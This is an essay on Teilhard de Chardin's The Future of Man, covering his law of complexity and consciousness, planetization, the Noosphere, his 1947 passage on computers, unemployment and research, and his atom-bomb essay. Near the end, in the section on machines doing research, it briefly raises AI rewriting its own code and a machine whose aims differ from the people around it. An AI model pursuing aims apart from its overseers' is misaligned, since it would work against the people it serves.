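# Teilhard de Chardin's The Future of Man: technology, planetization and the ultra-human

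## The book and its argument for an ultra-human future

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) was a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who held that humanity is still evolving, now more through its societies than through its bodies. He took a doctorate at the Sorbonne, taught geology at the Institut catholique in Paris and worked for years in China. His order let him publish as a scientist but restricted his writing on human origins where it touched on theology. *Teilhard de Chardin, the “Six Propositions,” and the Holy Office* (Kemp, 2019) traced the conflict to a short 1922 note in which Teilhard found no acceptable place for Adam in the historical record. The note reached Jesuit headquarters in Rome, and in 1925 the head of the order required him to affirm six propositions of doctrine. Teilhard balked at the fourth, that the whole human race descends from Adam, but then signed.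 He lost his Paris teaching post anyway and went back to China. Later he planned a second part, on religion, for his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*. According to *Heart of Matter*, a posthumous volume of his writings, his superiors ordered him to keep to science. He died in New York with his major speculative books unpublished.

*The Future of Man* (*L'Avenir de l'homme*) was published in French in 1959, four years after Teilhard's death, and in Norman Denny's English translation in 1964. It contains 22 essays and lectures, written between 1920 and 1952, and a short conclusion. The website Religion Online lists the translation as Teilhard de Chardin (1959), *The Future of Mankind*, using the French edition's date and altering the title. Several of the essays had already appeared in French reviews such as *Études* and the *Revue des Questions Scientifiques*, so the same page's claim that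 the Church prevented him from publishing during his lifetime is too broad for this book. Others, including a central essay on the ultra-human, had not been published before. Teilhard wrote for different audiences over three decades and often repeated himself, so a reader has to piece the argument together from several essays.

The Church's reservations about Teilhard continued after his death. The Holy Office's *Monitum on the Writings of Fr. Teilhard de Chardin, SJ* (1962) set the science aside and warned that his works abound in ambiguities and "even serious errors" that offend Catholic teaching. It urged bishops, seminary rectors and university presidents to protect the young in particular, but it did not name specific works or ban them. In 1981, some newspapers interpreted a Vatican letter marking the centenary of his birth as a change of position, and the Holy See's press office replied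 that the warning still stood.

Teilhard usually presented his argument as natural science, but he was more candid about its basis in *The Position of Man in Nature and the Significance of Human Socialization* (Teilhard de Chardin, 1947). The essay reduces the case to three propositions: life is the central phenomenon of the universe, human thought is the central phenomenon of life, and social organization carries human thought further. For Christians he added a fourth, that the Church is the axis around which human society forms. He believed that scientists almost unanimously accepted the first two and that the dispute began with the claim about society. That was a generous estimate, because he reported in the same essay that many biologists declined to rank living things at all. He granted that none of the propositions is "rigidly deductive". Each is "a kind of choice", and he chose by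 asking which view made the facts most coherent.

### Consciousness and complexity

The argument starts from a definition of complexity that Teilhard gave in *Life and the Planets*, a lecture at the French embassy in Peking in March 1945. He called a thing complex to the degree that it has many elements and that those elements are tightly organized. He counted atoms, molecules, cells and animals as true units, but considered a heap of sand or a star a mere aggregate because it has no organized centre, however many grains or atoms it contains.

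He then arranged the true units on a scale. The 92 chemical elements, from hydrogen to uranium, are at the bottom. Molecules are above them, including haemoglobin, to which he gave a molecular weight of 68,000. Viruses have molecular weights in the millions. The simplest cells must contain billions of atoms, and a duckweed plant has about 4 × 10²⁰. At around a million atoms, the level of viruses, matter begins to behave as though it were alive. The units also appeared in the history of the universe in the same order as on the scale, which Teilhard took as a sign that he was measuring something real.

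Counting atoms soon stops being useful as a measure of complexity, because the totals become impossible to estimate and the number and quality of the links between the parts matter more than the number of parts. Teilhard therefore made what he called a change of variable. He argued that more complex creatures are more conscious, so above the level of the virus one can measure complexity by consciousness, and consciousness in practice by the development of the nervous system. Human beings rank highest on that measure.

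Teilhard extended his law of complexity and consciousness down to the simplest matter as well as upwards. In *A Great Event Foreshadowed*, dated Peking, 25 December 1945, he asked readers to "postulate in principle" that every particle has some consciousness, in proportion to its complexity. He compared this to how mass varies with speed, an effect that is presumably always present but noticeable only at the far end of the range. Much of the matter that seems dead is therefore "imperceptibly alive". On his scale, the first signs of life appear in viruses, and the human brain is the highest known point.

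Observation supports some of this, since matter does come in levels of organization and animals with elaborate nervous systems do show richer behaviour. The consciousness of atoms is an assumption, as the word "postulate" indicates. The change of variable is also a problem. If the nervous system is the measure of both consciousness and complexity, the two must rise together, and their agreement among animals is no longer evidence for the law.

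### Why human groups converge

Near the top of the scale, human beings not only know things, as animals do, but also know that they know. Teilhard called this power Reflection. Denny explained in his translator's note that he spelt the word "Reflexion" wherever Teilhard meant the whole species coiling in on itself. Teilhard saw this coiling and the individual's power of reflection as two sides of one event.

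Other species spread out like a fan, break into sub-species and eventually stagnate or die out. In *The End of the Species* (December 1952), Teilhard de Chardin wrote that humanity "folds back its branches upon itself", a process he called Convergence. He had fossils in mind as well as politics, because the earliest human forms seemed to him to belong to evolutionary lines far more independent of one another than any human groups have been since.

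Teilhard admitted that reflection at first drives people apart, because a creature that can think about itself tends to live for itself. But he argued that people learn to reflect and discover their own depth only in relation to others, so the power of thought can develop fully only in company. *How May We Conceive And Hope That Human Unanimization Will Be Realized* (Teilhard de Chardin, 1950) describes a "mental curvature" that adds to the curvature of the globe. He wrote that nothing in history has ever stopped an idea from spreading, and that minds pursuing the truth come into contact whether they like it or not.

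The curvature of the globe is the more tangible pressure. The Earth's surface is closed, and a growing population has filled its continents. Faster communication extends each person's reach, which has the same effect as shrinking the planet. Teilhard described a loop in which crowding forces people to organize and invent, invention demands more reflection, and reflection and invention widen each person's radius of action, which crowds people further. He suggested that if the Earth had kept expanding, living things might never have got past the single cell, and scattered human beings would never have reached the neolithic stage.

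Teilhard's test case was the Second World War, which had ended less than four months before he dated the planetization essay. He argued that nations go to war to detach themselves from one another but come out more entangled than before, and he called the wars of 1914–1918 and 1939–1945 "two successive turns of the screw". As evidence, he pointed to the airfields on Polynesian islands, the whole armies that had crossed from one hemisphere to the other, the refugees scattered over the world, and the people everywhere anxiously following the same daily news.

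Teilhard called the outcome Planetization, the stage at which convergence takes in the whole Earth and humanity becomes one organized body. He saw it as the third step in a series. Molecules joined into living cells, cells joined into animals and finally human beings, and human beings are now joining into something larger. In his account, people already form a thinking layer, the Noosphere, around the layer of life, the biosphere. The Noosphere has a common memory, which education passes on, and a communication network, which he likened to a nervous system.

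Only part of this argument rests on observation. The Earth's closed surface, its rising population and the increasing movement of people and news were plain facts in 1945. But these examples only show contact, and people in contact can still hate each other. Teilhard himself wrote that people had "never more vehemently rebuffed and detested one another". To get from contact to a rise in consciousness, he needed the law of complexity to hold for societies as it does for cells, which is an analogy. He knew that most anthropologists called it a metaphor. In *The End of the Species*, he replied by asking what other form of energy could explain the joint growth of organization and consciousness in human history. This shifts the burden of proof to his critics but doesn't establish his claim, since the growth may have many causes and no single energy behind it. He was also more certain of the outcome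 than his caveats justify. He conceded that finding determinism everywhere in history is "certainly dangerous", but in the same paragraph asserted that an overriding determinism drives humanity together.

### From selection to invention

If societies continue evolution, then evolution must now work differently, because societies do not grow by natural selection alone. In *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences* (September 1947), Teilhard de Chardin used this point to settle an old dispute among biologists. One side, which he traced to Darwin, explained the rise of complex creatures by external causes, with chance producing endless combinations and selection keeping the successful ones. The other, which he traced to Lamarck, explained it by an internal cause, something akin to purpose or invention. Teilhard wrote that the neo-Darwinians are "possibly and indeed probably" right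 about evolution before humanity. But he argued that humans plainly act on purpose, and that if their inventions are part of evolution, purpose has become one of its causes. He concluded that a "Darwinian" era of selection gives way to a "Lamarckian" era of invention.

Teilhard argued that complexity had produced consciousness, which now deliberately produces more complexity in a chain reaction he called the rebound of evolution. People rearrange their societies knowingly, and he thought science was also on the verge of controlling heredity and the growth of the body. He acknowledged that chance and selection still play an enormous part in human life and that invention's part is small by comparison, but he expected all further advance to come from invention.

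This is the least speculative step in Teilhard's argument. Methods, tools and institutions do change by design, and they change far faster than bodies. Whether that change counts as evolution in the biologist's sense remains open. Teilhard himself says the argument holds "provided always that we accept the organic nature of the social phenomenon", which is the same analogy between a society and a living body as before.

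Invention depends on people wanting to invent, whereas selection works on creatures whether or not they care where it leads. This consequence of the rebound shapes everything Teilhard wrote about the future. He observed that human energy can swing between enthusiasm and revulsion, and that a workman or scientist who is "browned off" produces little. Even with mountains of coal and oceans of oil, humanity might wither if it lost the taste for going on. He concluded that evolution now needs a morality and a faith to keep it moving.

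### What the ultra-human is

Three essays from 1950 describe where the process leads. Teilhard de Chardin wrote *On The Probable Coming of an 'Ultra-Humanity'* in January, and it remained unpublished until the book appeared. It divides human development into an anatomical phase and a social one. In the first, the brain grew and folded on itself until it reached its present form with the cave artists of the last Ice Age. Then this growth stopped, "at least temporarily", and social development took over. The arrangement of the neurons may not have changed in thirty thousand years, but techniques, ideas and shared passions have multiplied beyond comparison.

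The ultra-human is a state of humanity as a whole, in which people think and act together to a degree they cannot at present. Nobody becomes ultra-human alone, by having a better brain or a longer life. Teilhard compared present humanity to an embryo, which becomes an adult by organizing the cells it has, along with many more. Machines help a crowded species organize itself, but the ultra-human is made up of persons. In his 1945 embassy lecture, Teilhard argued that only "reflective, personalized elements" could form such a whole. In 1952 he dismissed the idea of a future golden age of comfort as a "bourgeois" paradise and said that humanity hungers for more being, which he distinguished from well-being.

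Crowding alone cannot produce this state. In the essay on human unanimization, Teilhard observed that the two greatest scientists in the world may work on the same problem and detest each other. Pressure can bring people together physically and even intellectually without making them care for one another. He therefore expected unification to happen in two stages, first by force, through compression, and then freely, through attraction, as people come to want the same thing and love one another for their part in it. He called this growth of a common mind and will unanimization. In the planetization essay, he had called the conviction that would start it the Sense of Evolution, a shared awareness of taking part in an advance. He thought that without this conviction planetization would turn people into parts of a mechanism, a danger his critics took more seriously than he did.

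The evidence for this attraction is thin, as Teilhard partly admitted in 1950 when he wrote that it would be "premature" to say the new force yet played any very explicit part in politics. He read the rapid succession of democracies and totalitarian regimes over the previous 150 years as a sign that people were recovering a sense of belonging to one species, but the same history supports much more pessimistic readings. He also cited his own experience, reporting in 1945 that he had found "a hundred times" that he felt an immediate bond with anyone who shared his hope for the future, whatever their country, creed or class, though enthusiasts for most causes could report the same.

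Teilhard expected the growth of the ultra-human to end in a threshold like the one that human beings crossed when they first began to think. Consciousness had then turned back on itself in a single brain, and he expected humanity as a whole to do the same at what he called a critical point of collective reflection. In *From the Pre-Human to the Ultra-Human*, dated April 1950, he considered whether the species might instead grow old and fade, as individuals do. He saw no reason to expect this, because bodies wear out from the way they are built and he could find no comparable cause of decay in a living mass the size of the Noosphere. "If I had to bet on it", he wrote, he would bet on a sudden blaze. In 1945 he put the second threshold thousands or even millions of years off. In 1950 he wrote that humanity still had hundreds of thousands of years ahead of it, and probably millions, but added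 in a footnote that the acceleration of human affairs might shorten the estimate considerably. In *The Directions and Conditions of the Future*, he cautioned against any precision, writing that it would be an error to talk as though biology could forecast the way astronomy does.

### Trans-humanity and Omega

Teilhard called what lay beyond the second threshold "trans-humanity". The ultra-human is a historical condition of people living on the Earth, so in principle someone could observe whether it had arrived. It would pass into trans-humanity at the end, when thought leaves matter behind and enters "another sphere of the Universe", a change that no observation could confirm or rule out. He had no interest in escape by rocket, which in his view only postponed the end. In the embassy lecture he remarked that if travel between planets were practicable, it was hard to see why nobody had yet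 invaded us.

In the same lecture, Teilhard de Chardin named the destination of this passage "the point Omega". He hypothesized that it was a divine centre at the far end of the axis of complexity, where minds could unite while remaining distinct persons. In this hypothesis, as the planet cooled physically, a growing awareness of Omega would warm it psychically, until humanity detached itself from the Earth in an event that might look like death from outside. He identified Omega with God, and in 1947 he matched the final threshold with the Second Coming of Christian doctrine. In a note at the head of *The Formation of the Noosphere*, he stated that his biological synthesis made no claim to replace or exclude the theological account of human destiny.

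In January 1950, Teilhard set out two answers to the question of whether the ultra-human depends on Omega. In the "collectivist" answer, which he associated with Marxism, a worldwide circuit of minds in sympathy with one another is enough, and no centre ever appears. In the "personalist" answer, which was his own, a crowd of minds cannot hold together without a real person at its centre to love. He argued for this view at length but left the question open when he listed the points he considered indisputable. These were that humanity must become a natural unity on a planetary scale and that it is still in its infancy. Even these claims go beyond what the facts of crowding and communication can support.

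Teilhard infers that Omega exists from what people need. He argues that thinking beings will not keep working for a future that ends in nothing, and that evolution now depends on their work. If evolution is to go on, he concludes, what is best in consciousness must survive the death of the planet. The first premise is a claim about psychology, and many people who expect no such survival have worked hard for posterity. Even if the premise is true, humanity could need this hope and still be wrong. Teilhard saw this gap, and wrote in 1947 that the conclusion follows unless one prefers to believe in a world "destined to miscarry through a fault in its construction". He did not believe in such a world, and his reason at this point was faith.

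## Computers and machines as parts of a collective brain

Teilhard thought that the organized humanity that would cross the final threshold, however remote, was already growing and that a biologist could describe its parts. He attempted this in *The Formation of the Noosphere*, the essay in which he wrote about electronic computers. A Louvain journal, the *Revue des Questions Scientifiques*, published it in January 1947. In *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere*, the philosopher Clément Vidal (2021) quoted the essay passage by passage, commented on its claims and corrected the English translation in places. Vidal also noted that Teilhard's friend Pierre Charles, a Belgian Jesuit, wrote the opening disclaimer about theology, evidently to protect him from religious critics.

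Sociologists since Auguste Comte had increasingly described society as an organism. Teilhard wanted to take this literally, but he saw the danger of "absurd and oversimplified parallels" that would turn humanity into one large animal. He therefore looked for systems in society that do the work of bodily organs, allowing for the change of scale. He examined culture as an organ of heredity, machinery as a set of limbs and tools, and research as a brain. Vidal suggests thinking of functions rather than organs, because some bodily functions, such as immunity, are not confined to one place.

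### Heredity outside the body

Teilhard started from an objection by the biologist Jean Rostand, who had remarked that centuries of human effort had not changed our chromosomes. A baby born today is as helpless as one born a hundred thousand years ago, so all our progress might seem superficial. Teilhard granted the biology for the sake of argument, but he replied that the comparison requires imagining a child without a society, and that nobody can remove a child from society without mutilating the child. Children grow up inside what he called a matrix of language, schools, libraries, museums, laws, religions and sciences, and they inherit from it most of what makes them able to live as modern people.

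Teilhard borrowed an example from the naturalist Eugène Marais. A young otter that has never seen a river knows what to do when put in the water, because its chromosomes carry the behaviour. A baboon born in captivity blunders badly when set free, because it has missed what other baboons would have taught it. Teilhard thought that this second kind of heredity, through example and education, began among animals and became dominant in humans. Because this knowledge is stored outside any one person, it can keep growing after its contributors die, and he asked what system of chromosomes could hold as much.

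This part of the essay has aged well. Vidal notes that researchers now study the same thing under the names cultural evolution and dual inheritance, and adds that ideas can spread within a single generation, whereas genes pass only from one generation to the next. But Teilhard was wrong to write that education preserves knowledge "infallibly". Societies have lost languages, books and crafts, and knowledge kept outside the body can disappear while the people survive.

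### Tools and the network of machines

Teilhard thought human tools succeeded because they are separate from the body. Other animals turn their own bodies into tools, so that paws become pincers, hooves or wings, and faces grow beaks and tusks. Each adaptation is useful, but it commits the species to one way of life, which Teilhard called a blind alley. Human ancestors kept versatile limbs and had the intelligence to make separate tools, so a person can put down a spade and pick up a pen. Teilhard credited the observation to the philosopher Édouard Le Roy and concluded that humans had multiplied their mechanical power without giving up their freedom of choice.

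Teilhard thought that earlier writers had missed how much invention is a collective process. One person may invent a tool, but it soon belongs to everyone, and later inventors build on it. He argued that the locomotive, the dynamo, the aeroplane, the cinema and the radio all grew from "an existing mechanical world-state". An aeroplane, for example, needs engines, refined fuel and light metals, each made by an industry with its own machines. He therefore wrote that there had long been no isolated inventors or machines. He expected all the machines on Earth to form "a single, vast, organized mechanism".

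Vidal accepts the general picture but notes that technology spreads less evenly than Teilhard implied. Gunpowder spread slowly, and many people in Africa adopted mobile phones without ever having a landline. Vidal suggests that Teilhard could call the spread of inventions immediate because he was thinking on the timescale of evolution.

Some of Teilhard's language makes machines sound almost alive. He wrote that passive machines give birth to active ones, and active ones to automatic ones, and that a tool separated from the body develops "a kind of autonomous vitality". Vidal guesses that Teilhard meant something like the progression from a shovel to an engine to a computer. The website Techgnosis interprets such passages to mean that technologies now take a direct part in their own evolution. This interpretation fits Teilhard's description of how designs branch and improve, but he placed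 the "inventive core" of the whole apparatus in the thinking centre of the Noosphere, which in this essay consists of human minds working together.

### The computer passage

The third organ is the brain. Following the biologist Julian Huxley, Teilhard compared the nerve cells in a human brain with the hundreds of millions of people who think collectively, and called the larger system a "Brain of brains". Earlier in the essay, he had described machines as freeing people from physical work. He now gave them a constructive role as well, because they help bring thinking people together.

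Teilhard thought first of radio and television, which he said already joined everyone in a sort of "etherized" universal consciousness. He suggested that they might anticipate direct telepathic communication between brains. He also discussed "the insidious growth of those astonishing electronic computers", which pulse with signals "at the rate of hundreds of thousands a second". They relieve the brain of tedious and exhausting work. More importantly for him, they increase the "speed of thought", which he considered essential and too little noticed, and so prepare "a revolution in the sphere of research". He added the electron microscope, which had begun to close the gap between the cell and the largest molecules people could observe directly.

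By "insidious", Teilhard probably meant that the growth of computers was going unnoticed, since everything else he wrote about them here is praise, though the word sounds like a warning in English. Vidal corrects several other words against the French, but not this one. Ebacher (1970), in *Évolution technique et progrès humain selon Teilhard de Chardin*, paraphrased the same pages using *machines à calculer*, or calculating machines, which suits the devices of 1947 better than "computer", with its modern associations.

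Teilhard named no particular machine, but his figure is about right for the period. ENIAC, the American electronic computer unveiled in February 1946, ran on a clock of 100,000 pulses a second. It needed 20 pulses for one addition, so it performed about 5,000 additions a second. His figure is therefore plausible if "signals" means electrical pulses, but far too high if it means calculations. Even 5,000 additions a second let scientists attempt problems that would have taken years by hand, which supports his point about research.

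Techgnosis dates the passage to the early 1950s, several years too late. In *The Human Rebound of Evolution*, Teilhard de Chardin referred readers back to the essay and dated it January 1947. Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of *Noema Magazine*, similarly places Teilhard's vision of a connected world "back in the 1950s". In January 1947, the public had known about ENIAC for less than a year, and very few people had any reason to connect computers with the future of human thought.

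### The limits he set

Teilhard pointed out that this collective brain differs greatly from an ordinary brain because each of its units is a human being who reflects independently, whereas nerve cells do not think. He did not claim that the collective brain was a person, and he wrote that no distinct centre of superhuman consciousness had yet appeared on Earth to do for humanity what the "I" does for the cells of a brain.

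Teilhard claimed that people thinking together can produce ideas that no individual could produce alone. His examples were the atom, evolution and the long history of living things. No one person could have worked these out or can fully master them now, yet they have changed how everyone sees the world. This is a reasonable description of science, but it does not require a collective consciousness, because many people can contribute to an idea and many others can learn it while each person thinks separately.

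Teilhard warned that it would be "rash and often absurd" to pursue the comparison with a body in detail, but he declared its general line "definitely proved", arguing that heredity, machinery and mind work together as a functioning whole. That conclusion is too strong, because a railway also has parts that work together and few people would call it alive. Vidal similarly argues that the comparison with a brain is worth exploring but proves nothing by itself, since two systems with huge numbers of parts may have little else in common.

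In the essay, automatic machines carry out human purposes and computers speed up human thought. It does not discuss machines with aims of their own. Teilhard still thought of machines in this way two years later, in a book written in 1949. Lafontaine (2002), in *Teilhard de Chardin, prophète du cyberespace*, found that the book refers directly to cybernetics, the new science of control and communication, and that Teilhard saw cybernetic machines as a chance to "complete" the growth of humanity's brain.

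### Unemployment and research

Teilhard used this picture to explain unemployment, which he thought looked disquieting but was "reassuring". Machines had put tens of millions of people out of work, and economists were horrified that the system was rejecting the human energy it was supposed to use. Teilhard advised them to look at biology, where he thought life had always advanced by making some activities automatic and so releasing energy for others. Economists themselves, he argued, can reason only because their internal organs run without attention and because society is organized well enough to give them leisure. He thought the same thing was happening to humanity as a whole, as machines freed more and more people from working with their hands. He therefore considered it "a biological absurdity" to end unemployment by putting people back into the machine.

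Teilhard then asked what the energy released by machines was for, and his answer was research. Earlier researchers had been a few isolated and rather odd people, whom he called "the inquisitive", but by 1947 there were hundreds of thousands, working in teams. He concluded that research was becoming the principal function of humanity and that the released energy was destined to flow into it. He thought people should use their new leisure for "a general and concerted effort of vision". Ebacher notes that Teilhard almost always discussed unemployment and research together, and cites versions of the argument from as early as 1933. Its origin in the Depression may explain why he wrote of tens of millions of unemployed. Unemployment did not increase steadily as he expected. Industrial countries continued to mechanize in the decades after 1947, but their unemployment was very low for much of that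 time.

The comparison with the body also leaves out income, because a worker replaced by a machine loses a wage, while the brain loses nothing when digestion becomes automatic. Teilhard did not explain who would support the unemployed while they turned to research, or how a dismissed factory worker would get into a laboratory. Ebacher, who was broadly sympathetic, thought that Teilhard's optimism could seem naive and that he came close to ignoring the misery that technical change brings. Teilhard's tone later hardened, and Lafontaine quotes him as writing in 1949 that nothing is more unjust or more futile than to protest against the growing unemployment to which the machine inexorably leads.

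Teilhard's forecast for research was partly right. Vidal cites a UNESCO count of 8.8 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2018, nearly 14% more than in 2014, but they made up only about 0.11% of the world's population. On that basis, Vidal declines to call research the principal function of humanity, and he suspects that Teilhard was showing a scientist's professional bias. Growing food and caring for children still occupy far more people, and the collective brain could not survive without this work.

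Teilhard did not expect freed time and better machines to be enough. That same January, Teilhard de Chardin (1947) considered in *The Place of Technology in a General Biology of Mankind* whether industry was a dead weight crushing humanity. Ebacher quotes his conclusion that technology makes an ideology necessary. Teilhard made the same demand for a shared faith when he wrote about the rebound of evolution.

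### What the passage foresaw

The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan did much to make Teilhard known as a prophet of electronic media. In *The Humanities in the Electronic Age*, McLuhan (1961) gave him lasting credit for "having correctly defined the major change of our age". He cited a passage in *The Phenomenon of Man* about railways, cars, aircraft and radio waves, in which Teilhard says that each person is now present in every corner of the Earth at once. The praise therefore concerned communication, not Teilhard's passage on computers. Lafontaine shows that McLuhan went further in *The Gutenberg Galaxy*, where he described the Noosphere as a technological brain and wrote that the world had become a computer. This changes Teilhard's meaning, because Teilhard's collective brain is made of people, and electronic equipment only connects them and helps them think.

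In *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, Steinhart (2008) credits Teilhard with discussing a global system of computation and communication, and reports that some people consider him the first to have envisioned the internet. Vidal notes more precisely that Teilhard named communication networks and computers in the same paragraph but never connected them, as the internet does. Vidal thinks Teilhard came very close to the idea but underestimated computers, because he expected them to transform research and they have transformed society as a whole.

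Even a perfect prediction of the internet would not prove the larger claim that humanity could think as one being. A network can connect people without thinking, just as a telephone exchange connects thousands of conversations without taking part in any of them. Collective thought would require a centre that brings separate thoughts together, and Teilhard himself said that none had appeared. Vidal is more hopeful. He cites the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman, who found that the brain processes involved in conscious experience are both highly integrated and highly differentiated. Vidal thinks that enough of both on a planetary scale might produce a global self-consciousness. Researchers can look for this combination, but heavy internet traffic is not evidence of it. Vidal himself warns that a large number of parts does not guarantee the right kind of organization.

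Vidal recounts that Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, was inspired by the way the brain associates ideas and wanted computers to link information as freely. Vidal sees this as a case of people making an analogy stronger by believing in it. But if the web resembles a brain because someone designed it to, the resemblance is poor evidence that a law of nature was driving humanity to develop a collective brain. Teilhard could have replied that evolution now works through deliberate invention, though that reply assumes the theory that the web is supposed to confirm.

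Lafontaine objects that writers who present technology as the next stage of evolution encourage a deep political conservatism. Her example is Nicholas Negroponte, the director of MIT's new media laboratory, whose book on digital life stresses that the changes under way are evolutionary and irrevocable, which would leave voters nothing to decide. Elsewhere she compares Teilhard's view of unemployment with that of Philippe Quéau, a UNESCO official who in 2000 described unemployment as the possible start of a new age. Quéau also criticized the unequal distribution of wealth and of access to technology, so admirers of Teilhard do not have to accept whatever the market produces. But Teilhard's essay gives them little help in objecting, because it treats the loss of work as a natural process and says almost nothing about who should benefit.

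### When machines do the research

Commentators now apply the essay to artificial intelligence. Gardels treats AI as the part of the Noosphere that makes sense of the data flowing through the internet, a role close to the one Teilhard gave computers. The Center for Christogenesis goes further and argues that AI continues a "transcendent trajectory in evolution itself", because humans have always extended their minds into tools. Teilhard would have recognized the argument about tools, but he wrote about tools that people direct, whereas AI systems can now carry out research tasks themselves, including writing software and proving theorems. Nonzero's *Artificial Intelligence and the Noosphere*, which opens with Teilhard's 1947 definition of the Noosphere, mentions the claim that AI is close to being able to rewrite its own code to improve itself.

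Teilhard's argument about unemployment depends on research remaining human work. He expected machines to take over manual labour and free people to think, just as automatic digestion frees the brain. If machines also take over much of the thinking, his argument has a serious problem, because the human energy they free no longer has research as its outlet.

Part of the argument can be saved, because he measured progress by the growth of human consciousness and valued discoveries for changing how people see the world. Most people had no part in discovering the atom, yet he thought the idea had enlarged everyone's mind. On that view, people could gain as much from a machine's discovery as from a physicist's, if they understood it. A result that no human could follow might still cure a disease or improve an engine, but it would add nothing to the shared vision he had in mind. His case for sending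 the unemployed into research would then become a case for educating them, and it would still leave open how they are to live.

The machines themselves might also count as thinking members of the Noosphere. Vidal imagines a worldwide network of people and AI systems from which a planetary consciousness might emerge. Teilhard did not apply his law of complexity and consciousness to computers in the 1947 essay, although it might seem to allow this. He used the nervous system as the law's measure. He also expected sympathy to draw the members of the Noosphere together. A machine could be highly intelligent without feeling any sympathy, and if its aims differed from those of the people around it, its intelligence would give it no reason to join them.

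## The atom bomb and his confidence in dangerous technology

In September 1946, four months before Teilhard's essay on the collective brain appeared, the Jesuit review *Études* published his *Some Reflections on the Spiritual Repercussions of the Atom Bomb*. The essay opens with the first test explosion, which took place near Alamogordo, New Mexico, on 16 July 1945, though Teilhard placed it in the "bad lands" of Arizona. He also mentioned the 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, but he named neither Hiroshima nor Nagasaki, where American bombs had killed more than 100,000 people. He referred to the war only in passing, when he mentioned its "quicker ending".

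Teilhard wanted to examine what the atom bomb had done to its inventors. He declined to discuss whether releasing atomic energy was right, and he left its control to "worldly technicians", asking only that they treat it as an international problem. He wrote that to fly, to beget or to kill for the first time is enough to transform a life, and he thought the bomb had transformed humanity in the same way.

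People could admire the physics behind the bomb and still criticize its use. Time reported that a group of clergymen, including A. J. Muste and John Haynes Holmes, sent President Truman a protest. They vigorously condemned the way the United States had used the bomb but were "grateful for the scientific achievement" behind it.

### A new sense of power

Teilhard ranked the bomb with fire, farming, steam and electricity as a turning point in history, but he thought it differed from them all because earlier inventors had used forces already at large in the world, as a sail catches the wind. The physicists had broken into the origins of matter and released a power that had seemed to belong to the stars. He noted that people must now think twice before some act "which might destroy the earth", then turned at once to the exaltation he thought they must feel.

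Teilhard imagined the scientists crouching in the desert before the explosion, worried less about destruction than about whether their equations would prove correct. To him, the successful test showed that people could use mathematics to control matter as well as describe it. It also showed the power of organized research, because a large team had finished in three years what isolated efforts might not have achieved in a century. He suggested that nothing in the universe could resist enough minds "sufficiently grouped and organized".

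That goes well beyond the example. The bomb worked because nature permits a nuclear chain reaction, and no number of minds could have produced one otherwise. Teilhard acknowledged that "a world crisis" had helped bring the researchers together, but that crisis was a war, and his best example of human unity in research was one side working in secret to defeat the other.

Teilhard expected that, after the atom bomb, scientists would create living matter from super-molecules, remodel the body with hormones, control heredity and sex through the genes, and free the mind with psychoanalysis. He reasoned that every effect comes from a suitable arrangement of matter, so success with the atom gave grounds for hope in every other field. Biologists have since learned to edit genes, but psychoanalysis has not given anyone comparable control over the mind. He concluded from these prospects that humanity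 now had to take part in its own making, an idea he called the rebound of evolution.

### Boredom, war and the final choice

Teilhard then turned to boredom, which he called "Public Enemy No. 1". Machines that produce and calculate were leaving people with more and more unused energy, and he expected nuclear power to add to it. He suggested that this might be the underlying cause of all our troubles, including wars, in which he thought nations release their surplus energy destructively for want of anything better to do. He offered no evidence. The governments that started the Second World War wanted territory and domination, and boredom does not explain those aims.

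Teilhard thought the bomb itself would help end war, because it had given humanity a taste for "super-creativeness" and a common task. He wrote that "it is war, not mankind, that is destined to be eliminated", in answer to people who said mankind was rushing to destroy itself. He thought weapons had become so destructive that they must make armed conflict impossible. More importantly for him, people would lose interest in war, because its triumphs would look trivial beside the conquests open to science. He wrote that working hard for a common object is the beginning of love, and so he saw even the Bikini explosions, "for all their military trappings", as signs that a humanity at peace was coming.

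Teilhard was less confident in his last pages. He thought conflicts might begin again, "and fiercely", on another plane, once people had to decide what to use their power for. They could choose a Promethean or Faustian spirit, in which humanity takes possession of a hostile universe for its own sake, or a Christian spirit of service, in which evolution ends in union with a centre greater than itself. He preferred the Christian spirit but said that a full comparison would take too long. In his view, the bomb had ultimately raised "the problem of God".

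### The conditions he attached

A year later, in *The Human Rebound of Evolution*, Teilhard de Chardin admitted the danger more readily. He wrote that invention begins like a child's game and then turns out to be deadly serious. He compared humanity to the sorcerer's apprentice, who has fumbled his way to forces so strong that he fears a disaster. Any new source of energy must stay under control and not run out, and he thought the same was true of the human power to invent. He looked to morality to control it and to a shared faith to sustain it.

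He had a largely traditional morality in mind. People must respect things, because whatever humanity builds will crumble if the workers lack conscience and professional integrity. They must also respect persons, and the more power they gain over living matter, the more careful they must be not to "falsify or outrage" the conscience of anyone around them. In a footnote he wrote that lying does little harm in a small group but becomes a major vice in a large society and, like hatred and weariness of life, a serious obstacle to the Noosphere. Earlier in 1947, in a short text on human rights that UNESCO later published, he had claimed for every individual an absolute right not to be deformed by coercion, and argued that society should organize people by persuasion.

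He also thought people must keep wanting to advance. They can criticize as well as invent, and he believed they would not commit to a task unless they could justify it to themselves.

Teilhard drew a much larger claim from these conditions. He thought morality was part of how the human machine worked, although he wrote that many people still treated it as a counterweight to be fitted from outside. Above a certain level, he argued, technical progress "necessarily and functionally adds moral progress to itself". This could mean that technology cannot advance for long without better morals, or that advancing technology produces better morals. His reasons support only the first, weaker claim, but he wrote as though they had established both. He cited the many people who warned of a growing gulf between technical and moral progress, but their warnings are better evidence that the gulf existed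 than that it was closing.

The bomb is a problem even for the weaker reading. Its builders needed honest measurements, careful workmanship and trust in one another's results, but no particular regard for the people of Hiroshima. Technical work depends on a narrow set of virtues within the team, and a team can have all of them while making something terrible.

### Certain or only possible

In *A Note on Progress*, written in 1920, Teilhard de Chardin called progress "the most dangerous of forces" and dismissed the hope that humanity would ever defeat suffering and evil on Earth. He expected a mature humanity to face a choice between "arrogant autonomy" and a love centred beyond itself. In a footnote, he denied trying to prove any "necessary or infallible" line of progress. He thought humanity was offered a way forward but could refuse it, as a person can refuse salvation.

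By January 1947 he sounded quite different. "Peace therefore is certain: it is only a matter of time", he wrote in *Faith in Peace*, while diplomats at the peace conference were quarrelling over details. He knew the objections that there have always been wars, that people seem to grow no better, and that animals have always struggled to survive. He replied that conflict comes from divergence, whereas humanity converges, and "converging branches do not survive by eliminating each other". He therefore saw recent wars as a clash between old surface currents and a deeper movement towards union.

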